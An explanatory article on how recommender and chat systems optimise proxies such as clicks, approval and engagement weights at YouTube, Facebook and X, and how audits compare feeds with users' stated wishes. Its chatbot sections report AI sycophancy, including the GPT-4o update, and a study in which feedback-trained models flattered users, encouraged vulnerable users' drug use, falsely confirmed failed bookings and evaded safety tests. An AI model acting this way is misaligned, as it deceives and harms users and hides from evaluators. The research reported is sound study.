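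Harmful and beneficial influence can look the same mathematically. In another of the paper's examples, conspiracy videos are worth −100 each to Bob as he is now and 100 each once he has become a conspiracy theorist, so turning him into one produces a net gain from the third video onwards. The numbers could be the same if the videos were piano lessons, but most people would then approve of the influence instead of objecting to it. Someone has to decide which changes are legitimate, because that can't be determined from clicks.

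*Constructive Alignment* (2026) instead proposes limiting how far a system may move someone's preferences, both in one step and in total. These limits still need a baseline, which the paper says depends on culture and stage of life. A total limit that suits an adult's news feed would be far too low for an app that teaches children to read.

Users can also set limits themselves. *Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) models people who notice their opinions drifting and ignore some recommendations to stop it. Under some conditions they are better off doing so, even though they see less content. This works only if they notice the drift, and Maya may not, since to her it may feel as if she has simply become interested in politics.

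### Chat assistants and the thumbs-up button

The same incentive appears in chat assistants trained on people's approval instead of clicks. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare or rate a model's answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answer they prefer. One result is sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear.

Sycophancy mostly caters to views the user already holds, like the short-sighted feed that shows Maya woodworking. But training on approval can also reward changing people, even when the system is trained on one answer at a time. As Carroll and colleagues pointed out in 2024, people rate an answer after reading it, so a persuasive answer can alter the judgment that determines its score. This resembles judging the feed by Maya's final taste.

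On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. In the company's early assessment, this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately, but together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

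The update did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's release process included no test for sycophancy, and the company went ahead because the users had responded well. It began to withdraw the update three days later. The trial failed as a check because, much like the new reward, it measured whether people liked the answers. OpenAI has since promised to block releases over problems with a model's behaviour even when user trials look favourable.

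OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This should reduce flattery that people tire of, just as a longer horizon reduces clickbait. But it could also create the incentive from Maya's example. If people who come to depend on reassurance are more satisfied months later, training on that satisfaction will favour answers that make them dependent.

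Sycophancy extends beyond that update. *Semantic Reward Collapse and the Preservation of Epistemic Integrity* (2026) recounts that Sharma and colleagues had already found it in five leading assistants, and that human raters tended to favour answers that matched the user's views over accurate ones. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) summarises a later test of 11 models by Cheng and colleagues. On average, the models protected users' self-image 45 percentage points more than people did, and in 48% of cases they supported whichever side of a moral conflict the user took.

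Training on approval doesn't necessarily increase sycophancy. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) proves that sycophancy grows with training when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the original model's highest-scoring answers. For example, if 20% of a model's answers endorse a user's mistake but 40% of its top-scoring answers do, training towards high scores will increase the share that endorse it. If raters dislike such answers and only 10% of the top-scoring ones endorse the mistake, the same training will reduce that share.

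### Training on the feedback of a vulnerable few

Half a year before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues tested what training on users' ratings might do in more extreme cases (*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, 2024). They repeatedly retrained a small open model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users played by other language models.

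In one setting, a user was unsure whether to do something harmful, such as trying cigarettes for the first time. Williams and colleagues assumed that users who went ahead would enjoy it at first and rate the rest of the conversation more highly. Training made the model leave out the risks and encourage the user, a chat version of the two-evening example. Williams and colleagues concede that this set-up is unrealistic. In another setting, a booking failed where the user couldn't see it, and the model learned to report that the booking had succeeded.

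The researchers then tested a therapy chatbot with only some vulnerable users, who would reward it for encouraging habits such as drug use. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise them from cues in their background and encouraged their habits, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. This maximises approval, because the other 98% would have rated the harmful answers badly.

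Standard safeguards were only partly effective. Even when conventional safety examples made up three-quarters of the training data, they did little to reduce the harmful behaviour, though they improved the model's scores on safety tests. Filtering out harmful conversations helped more in some settings. In the booking setting, it stopped the false confirmations, but the model then steered users away from booking, for example by asking whether they really wanted to go to New York in such weather.

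Williams and colleagues also tried training over as many as ten steps of conversation and saw no significant increase in harm compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to unstable training, so the result is weak evidence that longer horizons are safe. The users were simulated, and the vulnerable ones behaved as the researchers had instructed. Real people's ratings might be harder to exploit, or might reveal weaknesses that nobody thought to simulate.

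Published tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little change after the training, and none when only 2% of users were vulnerable. A random sample of 1,000 conversations from such a platform would include about 20 with vulnerable users, too few to change an average much. A standard test may draw out no harmful answers, because its questions lack the cues that trigger them. Another language model that read conversations like those used in training could spot the open encouragement of drug use, but it often missed the subtler steering. Outsiders usually can't run even this check, because the company holds the conversations.

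## How ranking weights, business interests and content producers shape the result

Before software can rank items according to a goal, people at the company have to express that goal in numbers. Stray and colleagues looked at how large platforms had tried to improve their recommenders and found that the process had three steps. First, staff notice a problem and name it, such as clickbait. Next, they find a way to recognise it in the data, usually by training a model on examples that people have labelled. Then they adjust the ranking to show more or less of it.

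Any of these steps can distort the goal. Staff mostly notice problems that affect people like themselves, and the labels capture only part of what they had in mind. Staff then add the new term to a score that also serves the company's other aims, and if its weight is small, it can have no practical effect. Once the change is live, content producers adapt to it.

### YouTube: clicks, minutes, stars

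In *On YouTube's Recommendation System* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, writes that the recommender is meant to help people find videos that they want to watch and that give them value. At first YouTube measured this by clicks. Some video makers learned to choose titles and thumbnails that promised more than the video delivered, so viewers clicked and soon left.

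In 2012 YouTube began to rank videos by watch time, the minutes people spend watching them. Views immediately fell by 20%, but the company kept the change and told video makers to focus on keeping people watching. Longer videos became common, although advertising gave makers another reason to lengthen them. Until 2020, a video had to last at least ten minutes to carry ads in the middle.

YouTube then concluded that some watch time was worth more than the rest. It began asking viewers to rate videos from one to five stars, and counts only time spent on videos with four or five stars as "valued watch time". Here is an invented example with three videos, each suggested to 100 people.

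| Video | Clicks | Minutes watched | Viewers who would give 4 or 5 stars | Valued minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misleading title | 20 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| Short repair guide | 5 | 30 | 80% | 24 |
| The same guide, padded | 5 | 45 | 40% | 18 |

Each measure ranks a different video first. Switching to minutes watched removes the advantage of a misleading title but favours padded videos, which ranking by star ratings then lowers.

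Few people answer surveys, so YouTube trained a model to predict the star ratings everyone else would have given, and checks its predictions against real ratings held back from training. Star ratings are still a proxy for value, but a better one than minutes watched. YouTube hasn't published how much weight the predicted ratings carry in the ranking, so outsiders can't tell how much they changed it.

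They also can't easily tell why YouTube switched from clicks to minutes watched, because minutes were a better guide to what viewers liked and also made room for more advertisements. John Doerr's *Measure What Matters* (2018) recounts that managers set a target of a billion hours of watch time a day, which YouTube reached in 2016.

### Facebook: thirty points for a comment

In January 2018 Mark Zuckerberg announced that Facebook was changing its product teams' goal from helping people find relevant content to helping them have more "meaningful social interactions". He cited research suggesting that contact with people we care about is good for well-being, while passively watching videos may not be. He expected the change to reduce the time people spent on Facebook. Stray and colleagues describe the new measure as an explicit proxy for well-being and note that Facebook had published nothing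 about the measure's effects.

In 2021, Frances Haugen, a former Facebook product manager, disclosed thousands of internal documents. Keach Hagey and Jeff Horwitz of the Wall Street Journal used them to report how Facebook ranked posts in *Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place. It Got Angrier Instead*. A like was worth one point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text was worth five, and a "significant" comment was worth thirty. Facebook also multiplied these points according to whether the people involved were friends, members of the same group or strangers.

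Without those multipliers, a post with ten predicted likes and four predicted long comments would score 130 points, whether the comments were angry or kind, and a post with a hundred predicted likes would score 100.

Content producers noticed the effects of ranking. BuzzFeed's chief executive complained to Facebook that a divisive post about things white people say had spread widely while its gentler material struggled. Facebook's own researchers reported in 2019 that one Polish party's staff had moved from an even split of positive and negative posts to 80% negative, and that the staff blamed the algorithm. The figure is the staff's own estimate, and they had a reason to blame someone else, but they also knew their own behaviour well.

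Facebook's data scientists found that misinformation and toxic content were unusually common among reshared posts. In 2020 the company stopped ranking posts about politics and health higher when they were likely to start long chains of reshares. By then, however, it was protecting its proxy metric, meaningful social interactions, for its own sake. According to an internal memo, Zuckerberg did not want to extend the change to other topics if it would materially reduce that metric.

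Jeremy Merrill and Will Oremus of the Washington Post report in *Five points for anger, one for a 'like'* (2021) that Facebook cut the weight of the angry-face emoji from five times that of a like to four times in 2018, and to zero in September 2020. Users then saw less misinformation and less graphic violence but were as active as before.

Facebook replied to the Journal that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before the company existed and that a ranking change was not their source. That may well be true, but the documents support the narrower claim that the formula rewarded angry content and that some producers supplied more of it. Haugen chose which documents to copy, so her selection may leave out changes that went well.

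### X: the weights in public

Elon Musk, who bought Twitter in 2022 and renamed it X, has said it should maximise "unregretted user-seconds". Its ranking has to use proxies for this goal. In March 2023 the company published much of its code. *Why Does Misinformation Propagate Faster?* (Li and Gao, 2026) gives the ranking weights as 13.5 for a reply, 1 for a repost and 0.5 for a like. The weights soon changed, and the Knight First Amendment Institute noticed one change to the file shortly after the release.

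*A Code-Level Audit of X* (Bekavac and Mayer, 2026) found that the 2023 code also favoured accounts that paid for a blue checkmark, multiplying their posts' scores by 4 for viewers who followed them and by 2 for viewers who didn't. A paying stranger's post that scored 0.11 before the boost would have ranked above a non-paying stranger's post that scored 0.20. In the version X released in September 2025, these boosts are gone or no longer run. But the ranking model still receives the author's checkmark as an input, and may have learned to raise or lower posts because of it.

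Bekavac and Mayer started from the finished feed and traced each decision back through about 615,000 lines of code. They found 13 places where the running code depended on something X had withheld. The ranking weights were the most important omission for understanding the coded objective. All 30 were 0.0 in the public files and X set the real values elsewhere, so an outsider could see which actions the system predicted but not which ones raised a post's ranking. X also uses its language model, Grok, to label posts as "spam" or "low quality", and the release did not define either term.

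X published the code for a rewritten system in January 2026. Musk promised to do so again every four weeks (PPC Land, 2026). A Cornell computer scientist called the code "redacted" in Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026).

X disclosed much more in its code release of 13 August 2026. *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian report on the code, lists working weights, filters, systems for detecting spam and abuse, and the software that trains and runs the ranking model. A like still had a weight of 0.5 and a repost 1, but X had cut the weight of a reply to 5. Copying a post's link had a weight of 20, and reporting a post had a weight of −234.

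The weights apply to predicted probabilities, and people like posts more than a thousand times as often as they report them. Many readers wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes, and X added a comment to the code the next day to explain the error. The invented probabilities below show the effect.

| Action | Weight | Probability | Contribution to the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 2% | 0.0100 |
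| Reply | 5 | 0.2% | 0.0100 |
| Copy the link | 20 | 0.02% | 0.0040 |
| Report | −234 | 0.0015% | −0.0035 |

Copying the link has forty times the weight of a like but contributes less than half as much to the ranking. So the published weights alone don't show X's priorities. Readers would also need to know how often people take each action, but X released synthetic data instead of its records of users' behaviour. Some settings also differ between experimental groups.

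Outsiders also cannot confirm that X runs the code it published. Musk promised in July to open the entire codebase and to invite third parties to check it against the live system, according to TechNews' *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開* (2026).

Even so, the new code lets readers see how X put a stated goal into its formula. In July X announced that it would show people more posts from mutual followers, a change that Hutchinson (2026), in *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals*, thought should not have been necessary. *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, a blog post that works through the August code, explains that if two people follow each other, the weight of a reply rises from 5 to 20 for their original posts. A mutual follower's post with a 2% chance of a reply gains 0.3 points, and one with a 0.1% chance gains 0.015. The bonus therefore goes mostly to mutual followers who start conversations, and a photograph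 that people enjoy without replying gets almost nothing.

Li and Gao doubt that adjusting the weights can achieve much, because in a weighted sum, enough predicted likes can always make up for a lack of predicted replies. They regard likes and reposts as quick reactions and replies and quotes as thoughtful ones. In their data from the 2024 US election, replies made up 33% of the engagement with posts linking to unreliable sources, compared with 46% for reliable ones. In their simulation of the 2023 ranking, changing the weights hardly reduced the extra exposure of unreliable sources and sometimes increased it. A rule that held back posts without enough predicted replies and quotes did reduce the extra exposure, with no loss of engagement.

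Facebook's experience is a reason to be careful with this remedy. Facebook also treated comments as the thoughtful kind of engagement, and producers found that outrage was an easy way to get them. Li and Gao's simulation was calibrated on posts written under the old rule, so it can't show what people would write once visibility depended on replies.

### Sixteen things a ranking might be for

An operator might have aims besides engagement. *Recommendation Power* (Franck and Peitz, 2026) compares the advice an independent adviser would give with fifteen other objectives that may lead a recommender to give different advice.

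| Group | Objectives |
|---|---|
| Benchmark | Independent advice |
| Immediate gain | Earning from other firms' sales; selling the platform's own offers; extracting more from users; sponsored recommendations; creating advertising space; learning users' preferences |
| Future gain | Engagement and retention; shaping perceptions; steering demand to suit operations; dependence on the company's other products; preserving the platform's position as a gateway |
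| Influence, welfare and integrity | Persuasion for third parties; ideological and social influence; welfare and the public interest; integrity and safety |

Departing from independent advice isn't always bad for users. For example, a platform may hide a dangerous stunt from someone who would enjoy it, to keep people safe. One design can also serve several of these aims. A music service that puts an unfamiliar podcast at the top of the screen may have made the podcast, taken money to promote it, or wanted to find out whether the listener likes podcasts, and the screen looks the same in each case.

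*Foreclosure and Exploitation through Recommendation Power*, also by Franck and Peitz (2026), gives a simple formula for the effect of commercial interests on an online shop:

score = v − α × p

Here v is what the item is worth to the buyer, p is its price, and α depends on how much buyers' and sellers' gains count. If only the buyer's gains count, α is 1. If buyers and sellers count equally and every item costs the same to produce, α is 0, because the price only moves money from buyer to seller. If sellers count for more, α is negative and a higher price moves an item up the ranking.

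Suppose three kettles are worth £50, £54 and £52 to a buyer and cost £30, £40 and £46. With α at 1, the £30 kettle wins because it leaves the buyer £20 better off. With α at 0, the £40 kettle wins because it is worth the most to the buyer. If buyers get 40% of the weight and sellers 60%, α is −0.5 and the £46 kettle wins with a score of 75, against 74 for the £40 kettle and 65 for the £30 one. A shop that takes a percentage of each sale has a reason to lower α, and it could label any of these rankings "recommended for you".

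Self-preferencing means that a platform gives its own offers better positions than it would give the same offers from a rival. In the best-known case, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion in 2017 for placing its own price-comparison service in a prominent box at or near the top of its search results. The ranking rules that demoted other comparison sites did not apply to Google's own, and the highest-placed rival appeared on average on the fourth page of results, where hardly anyone looks. Google argued that the box improved the results because shoppers want to see products rather than links to more lists of them. The EU's Court of Justice upheld the decision in 2024.

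Google responded to the fine by letting rival services bid against its own for places in the box. This replaced self-preferencing with paid prominence. An auction treats all bidders alike, but the highest bidder may not suit the shopper best. Rivals complained that they had to give Google much of their profit to win. Google could now earn money from the top of the page without putting its own service first.

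### When producers write for the score

If a ranking score decides who gets an audience, it also affects what people make. *x-algo*, a free toolkit built from X's May 2026 code, offers to score and improve drafts. Days after the August release, Hutchinson (2026), in *X algorithm insights highlight key posting strategies*, passed on the advice that a copied link is worth forty likes. This advice treats the weights as points for actual actions, a mistake X had corrected. But producers respond to the score as they understand it, so those who believe the advice will still start asking readers to copy links.

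Nicole Immorlica, Meena Jagadeesan and Brendan Lucier analyse such competition in *Clickbait vs. Quality* (2024). Their creators can invest in quality, which is costly, or in tricks such as clickbait, which are cheap. Both attract engagement, but users dislike the tricks. In a stripped-down version with quality q and tricks t:

engagement = q + t

user's benefit = 1 + q − t

Users ignore any post whose benefit to them is below zero. If the platform ranks by engagement and tricks take no effort, each creator adds tricks until their amount, t, equals 1 + q, where q is the post's quality. That is the most users will put up with. The benefit is then zero however good the post is, because a creator who improves a post can add more tricks to it.

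If the platform recommended posts at random instead, creators would gain nothing by investing in quality or tricks. Both q and t would be zero, and users would get a benefit of 1 from each post. Immorlica and colleagues prove that engagement ranking can also be worse for users than random recommendations in their fuller model, where some users tolerate more tricks than others. They also show that quality and tricks should rise together, and they find this pattern in Twitter data. Making tricks harder to use can lower the average quality of what people see, because creators who use fewer tricks need less quality to compensate.

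The model probably exaggerates, because real creators also care about their reputations, and many earn money from loyal subscribers who would not forgive such treatment. But it shows why the harm can be hard to measure. Once every post has a benefit of zero, every order is equally good for users, so a researcher who reordered the existing posts would find nothing wrong with the engagement ranking. Yet if the platform announced that it would rank by benefit from now on, creators would drop the tricks and each post would be worth 1 + q.

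Franck and Peitz make the same distinction for markets. A comparison of two rankings can hold prices and sellers fixed or let them adjust, and the two approaches may give opposite results. Suppose a shop moves its own kettle to first place, above an equally good rival that costs £3 more. Buyers who switch to the shop's kettle save £3. If the rivals then stop selling kettles and the shop raises its price by £8, those buyers pay £5 more than they did at the start.

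### Mistake, interest or accident

If a platform promises friendly conversation but its users keep seeing arguments, the operator may have chosen a poor measure of friendliness. It may also be profiting from the arguments without disclosing it. Or it may have chosen a sensible ranking rule that came to reward arguments because of how producers and users, each for their own reasons, responded to it.

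Timing helps to tell these explanations apart. A poor proxy misranks posts from the day of the launch, when all the available posts predate the change. Producers need weeks or months to adapt. If the new ranking served users well on the first day and badly a year later, the proxy was adequate for the old posts and something changed in response to it. An operator can check by keeping a sample of posts from before the launch and ranking them under both the old and new rules.

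To detect a hidden interest, one has to look at what the operator does after it learns of the problem, especially whether it makes corrections that require giving up something it values. Any operator might fix a mistake when it loses nothing by doing so. When Facebook set the weight of the angry emoji to zero, activity didn't fall, so the decision is little evidence of what the company would have given up. Zuckerberg's reluctance to extend the change to reshares is more informative, because he had been warned about the harm and said what he would not sacrifice to reduce it.

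The Journal's documents also show that comments and original posts were declining in 2017, which worried Facebook. Its public announcement emphasized well-being. The documents are good evidence that the company had an additional motive, but not that well-being was a pretext. Facebook said at the time that showing fewer viral videos had cut the time people spent on it by about 50 million hours a day, and a company that cared only about engagement would be unlikely to make such a change. The most likely explanation of the Facebook case combines all three factors: the proxy was poor from the start, content producers made it worse, and the company's interest in activity slowed the repair.

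Published code can reveal a commercial interest directly, as the multipliers for paying accounts did, but it can also mislead when it includes parts that are no longer used. Bekavac and Mayer found references in X's 2025 release to filters against posts from "competitor" accounts and web addresses, but nothing in that release still called them. The filters are evidence about an earlier system, and an auditor who didn't check whether they were still in use would have wrongly accused X of filtering competitors' posts in its current code.

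Internal documents are better evidence, and a regulator may be able to demand them, but they won't always show that anyone intended the result. If a company keeps whichever tested changes raise revenue, and quarrels raise revenue, its feed will come to promote quarrels even if nobody wrote or thought that it should. The record of launches would show this. A regulator could look for changes that made users better off in the company's own tests but lost money, and count how many the company kept.

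## Comparing feeds with what users say they want

Researchers can see what a platform's ranking shows people without access to the company's code or internal documents. They can collect a person's feed and a second feed that the ranking did not arrange, ask the person what they want to see, and compare both feeds with the answer. This is one kind of audit, a systematic test of what a ranking system does. It is the most direct test of whether a feed serves its users' purposes, but the result depends heavily on how the researchers set it up.

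### Choices that decide the result

Amplification is the extra exposure an item gets from the ranking, compared with a baseline such as newest-first order. Suppose Nora follows a newspaper that posts 60 times a day and 19 friends who each post twice a day. The newspaper fills 30% of her ranked feed.

| Baseline | Newspaper's share of the baseline | Apparent effect of the ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Newest-first order | 61% | Halves the newspaper's exposure |
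| One post from each account she follows | 5% | Multiplies it by six |
| The mix Nora says she wants | 20% | Gives her half as much again as she wants |

All of these comparisons are correct, but only the one with her own answer bears on whether the ranking serves her.

Nora's answer also depends on what researchers ask. She can give a definite reply about a single post, but it covers only that post. An answer about her values in general might apply to everything in her feed, but it doesn't specify which posts she has in mind.

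The comparison also requires judging what each post contains. Readers understand the jokes and the context, but they may see hostility more readily in their opponents' posts than in their own side's. Language models can label thousands of posts cheaply, but they also make mistakes. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) compared a model's labels with human ratings of the values expressed in 4,562 posts, each rated by at least four people. On a scale from 0 to 6, the model differed from the average human rating by 0.95 points. A typical human rater differed from the average of the others by 1.07 points, so much of the model's error comes from disagreement about what the posts mean.

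In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) interviewed 20 young American adults who said they wanted high-quality news but engaged with posts from unreliable sources. They left out four people who showed no such gap, which was reasonable because they wanted to know how people explain the gap. But this means the study can't show how common the gap is.

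### Twitter's ranking against newest-first order

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, audited Twitter's main feed in February 2023. For each of 806 American users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten posts the ranking would have shown and, at the same time, collected the ten newest posts from the accounts the user followed. On average, two or three posts appeared in both sets. Some people took part up to four times, which gave 1,730 pairs of feeds.

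Participants then judged the posts from both feeds in random order. They rated the author's emotions and their own. If they considered a post political, they also said which way it leaned, whether it expressed hostility towards the other side, and how it made them feel about people on the left and right. Finally, they said whether they wanted Twitter to show them posts like this one. "Yes" counted as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

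The last column of the table gives the differences in standard deviations (SD), a measure of how much users' newest-first feeds varied.

| Average per post | Newest first | Twitter's ranking | Difference in SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.352 | 0.545 | 0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.306 | 0.412 | 0.27 |
| Reader's happiness (0 to 4) | 0.941 | 1.030 | 0.12 |
| Partisanship (0 to 2) | 0.151 | 0.202 | 0.24 |
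| Share of posts hostile to the other political side | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
| Feeling about one's own side (−2 to 2) | 0.060 | 0.074 | 0.08 |
| Feeling about the other side (−2 to 2) | −0.108 | −0.147 | −0.17 |
| Wanting such posts, all posts (−1 to 1) | 0.507 | 0.526 | 0.06 |
| Wanting such posts, political posts only (−1 to 1) | 0.519 | 0.465 | −0.18 |

All of these differences are statistically significant. The ranking also selected posts whose authors were sadder and more anxious, but not happier. The results were similar when GPT-4, rather than the readers, labelled the posts.

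Non-political posts count as zero on the political measures, so those measures rise if the ranking picks more political posts, even if the posts are no more hostile. This can't explain the whole pattern, because among political posts alone, authors were 0.75 SD angrier in the ranked feed.

People said they wanted the engagement-ranked posts slightly more than the newest ones overall, but wanted the ranked political posts less than the newest political ones. The ranking did better on revealed preferences, since Twitter's own experiments had found that people spend more time on the platform with it.

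Comparing the ranked feed only with newest-first order could not have shown this. Someone who follows a political commentator may want only his angriest posts but have no way to tell Twitter, and a ranking that picked those posts would serve that person well. But if this were the general explanation, users should have wanted the ranked political posts more than the newest ones.

Still, the average was well above zero in both feeds, so on balance people wanted even the political posts that the ranking chose. The audit is good evidence that the ranking served users' political wishes less well than chronological order did, but not that Twitter mostly showed people things they didn't want.

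The participants were younger than the Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, compared with 33%) and more likely to be Democrats (56%, compared with 43%). They judged each feed at only a few moments, so the audit can't show whether their feelings about the other side lasted.

### Sorting the same posts by people's answers

Milli and colleagues also built a third feed for each person from the ten posts that person most wanted, out of the roughly twenty they had judged. Their 2023 preprint gives the full results, along with those for a variant that took half a point off any post hostile to the other side. In that variant, hostile posts that the user wanted were ranked below other wanted posts but above posts that left the user indifferent.

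| Difference from newest-first order, in SD | Twitter's ranking | Sorted by answers | Sorted by answers, hostile posts last among equals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author's anger | 0.47 | 0.11 | −0.06 |
| Reader's happiness | 0.12 | 0.44 | 0.49 |
| Partisanship | 0.24 | 0.04 | −0.17 |
| Hostility to the other political side | 0.24 | 0.05 | −0.25 |
| Feeling about the other side | −0.17 | −0.10 | 0.05 |

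Users wanted the posts in the third feed much more, but only because the researchers had selected those posts using users' answers about what they wanted. The other outcomes are more informative. Sorting by those answers removed most of the anger and partisanship that Twitter's ranking had added.

However, partisanship and hostility fell mainly because the feed sorted by answers contained fewer posts from the reader's opponents and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the opponents made up 34% of political posts in Twitter's ranking, 33% in the feed sorted by answers, and 17% in the variant.

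The variant could halve these attacks and still match stated preferences equally well because the question was so coarse. If someone says yes to 12 posts out of 20, the software can't use those answers to choose ten of the 12. Milli and colleagues broke such ties first at random and then by hostility, and users' average score was 0.89 or 0.90 either way. An operator that ranked by simple survey answers would be just as free to choose how to break ties, and that choice could matter a great deal.

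Milli and colleagues had twenty posts to choose from, about half of which Twitter's ranking had already selected for engagement, whereas a real platform would choose from thousands. Civil posts from the other side may have been rare among the twenty, so the researchers can't say whether people would reject such posts if a feed offered them.

### Why newest-first order is not neutral

Newest-first order favours accounts that post often, such as Nora's newspaper and other news organisations. Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025), in *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, reanalysed the same data, using the feeds of 188 left-leaning participants and 188 similar right-leaning ones. Six of the ten accounts that reached the most people in newest-first order belonged to news organisations, including the New York Times, CNN and Fox News. None of the six was in the top ten of the ranked feed.

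People on the same political side also saw more of the same accounts in newest-first order than in Twitter's ranking. The score was 0.15 for newest-first order and 0.06 for Twitter's ranking, on a scale where 0 means politics makes no difference to which accounts people see in common. So someone worried about echo chambers might prefer the ranked feed, even though its posts were angrier.

The ranked feed concentrated attention on fewer accounts. Elon Musk reached 179 of the 376 participants through it, compared with 94 through the newest-first feed. Right-leaning accounts also gained exposure, but this advantage disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues allowed for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or reposted it, and whether it was verified. They describe what people saw and don't claim to prove what caused it. For example, feeds alone can't show whether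 Musk's prominence came from users' clicks or from a special rule.

The ranking also affects newest-first feeds. People find accounts to follow through their ranked feeds, and authors write posts they expect the ranking to favour. If the ranking has made everyone's posts angrier over the years, newest-first feeds are angrier too, and the difference between the two feeds understates the ranking's effect.

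### Nineteen values and 715 users

Another approach is to ask people what matters to them in life and see whether their feed favours posts that express those values. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues did this with 715 American X users in September and October 2024, in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (2026). They matched the sample to the population by ethnicity, gender and party.

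They used psychologist Shalom Schwartz's theory, which arranges 19 basic values in a circle. Neighbouring values, such as caring and tolerance, have similar motives, while values on opposite sides tend to conflict. The values fall into four groups. Self-transcendence includes caring, tolerance and protecting nature, and self-enhancement includes achievement and power. Openness to change covers independence, novelty and pleasure. Conservation covers security, tradition and obeying rules, not protecting nature.

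A browser extension collected each user's "For You" feed and the posts from accounts they followed, and a language model scored the values the posts expressed. The researchers estimated how much each value raised or lowered the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in "For You". Conservation values raised that chance the most, and self-transcendence values lowered it the most.

Epstein and colleagues used rank correlation to compare this with what users cared about. Rank correlation is 1 if two lists have the same order, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if they are unrelated. The table below applies it to the study's figures for the four groups and to two invented users.

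| Group of values | Amplification by X | Anna's order | Ben's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | 0.133 (1st) | 3rd | 1st |
| Openness to change | 0.034 (2nd) | 2nd | 3rd |
| Self-enhancement | −0.036 (3rd) | 4th | 4th |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 (4th) | 1st | 2nd |
| Rank correlation with X's order | | −0.4 | 0.4 |

The real study did the same with all 19 values and averaged the correlations over users.

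| Users' own values compared with | Everyone | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts by accounts they follow | 0.302 | no difference between the parties | no difference between the parties |
| Values that the ranking amplified | −0.150 | −0.229 | −0.041 |
| The same, in a replication | | −0.199 | 0.037 |
| Values that users thought it amplified | | 0.031 | 0.162 |

People follow accounts whose posts broadly express their values, but X's ranking selects from those posts in a way that correlates slightly negatively with the same values. This negative correlation was much stronger for Democrats. The replication confirmed the difference between the parties, but the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive, which weakens the claim that the ranking works against everyone's values. Users noticed the party difference but thought the ranking matched their values better than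 it did.

A single ranking for everyone could produce figures like these, so they don't imply that X learned what each person dislikes. Anna and Ben face the same ranking, but it suits only Ben. If X favoured posts about security and tradition for everyone, people who put caring and tolerance first would have negative correlations, and a party with more such people would have a lower average correlation.

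People may have wanted the posts even where the correlation is negative. Epstein and colleagues asked about values in life, while Milli and colleagues asked about particular posts and found that people wanted the ranked ones slightly more overall. Both results could hold for the same person, since someone who cares most about equality may want to read what its opponents are saying.

The analysis covers only posts from followed accounts, which can be a minority of the feed. *twitter thoughts for you*, a July 2026 blog post, describes a user whose followed accounts supplied 27% of the first 300 items in "For You". The analysis doesn't show whether the strangers' posts that fill the rest of such a feed fit users' values better or worse.

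### Angry replies and X's reply predictor

Epstein and colleagues looked for an explanation in what users did in the 24 hours after the extension collected their feeds. The table gives the correlations between users' own values and the values in posts they engaged with.

| Action | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Reposting | 0.408 | 0.284 |
| Liking | 0.254 | 0.222 |
| Replying | −0.070 | 0.056 |

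People mostly like and repost what they agree with, but they reply to both allies and opponents. *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), an article from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI), overstates the finding when it reports that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. These figures support that claim at most for Democrats' replies, and only weakly.

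Replies made up only 6.8% of engagement, but with the weights in X's 2023 code they would supply between half and two-thirds of the points from likes, reposts and replies. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this weighting creates a feedback loop in which Democrats reply to posts that offend their values, the software predicts more replies to such posts, and it shows Democrats more of them.

The evidence for the loop is thin. It rests on 961 engagements by 149 people, and if 6.8% of the engagements were replies, there were only about 65 replies. Nobody outside X knows whether the 2023 weights still applied in late 2024. Epstein and colleagues say that the explanation fits their findings but needs a causal test. Posts popular across the platform also matched Republicans' values better than Democrats', so Democrats may have had more to argue with. A study with more replies could compare people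 in the same party and check whether the feeds of those who often reply to opponents drift further from their values than the feeds of those who rarely do.

Better evidence for the role of replies came from Nikita Bier, X's former head of product. He responded to the study in a post quoted by 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). He wrote that the "largest contributor of seeing ragebait was the reply predictor", the part of the model that estimates how likely a user is to reply. Ragebait is content that provokes anger to get a response. Bier said X had known that angry replies led people to see more ragebait. The previous month, the company had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for friends' posts, which he said had cut ragebait roughly tenfold.

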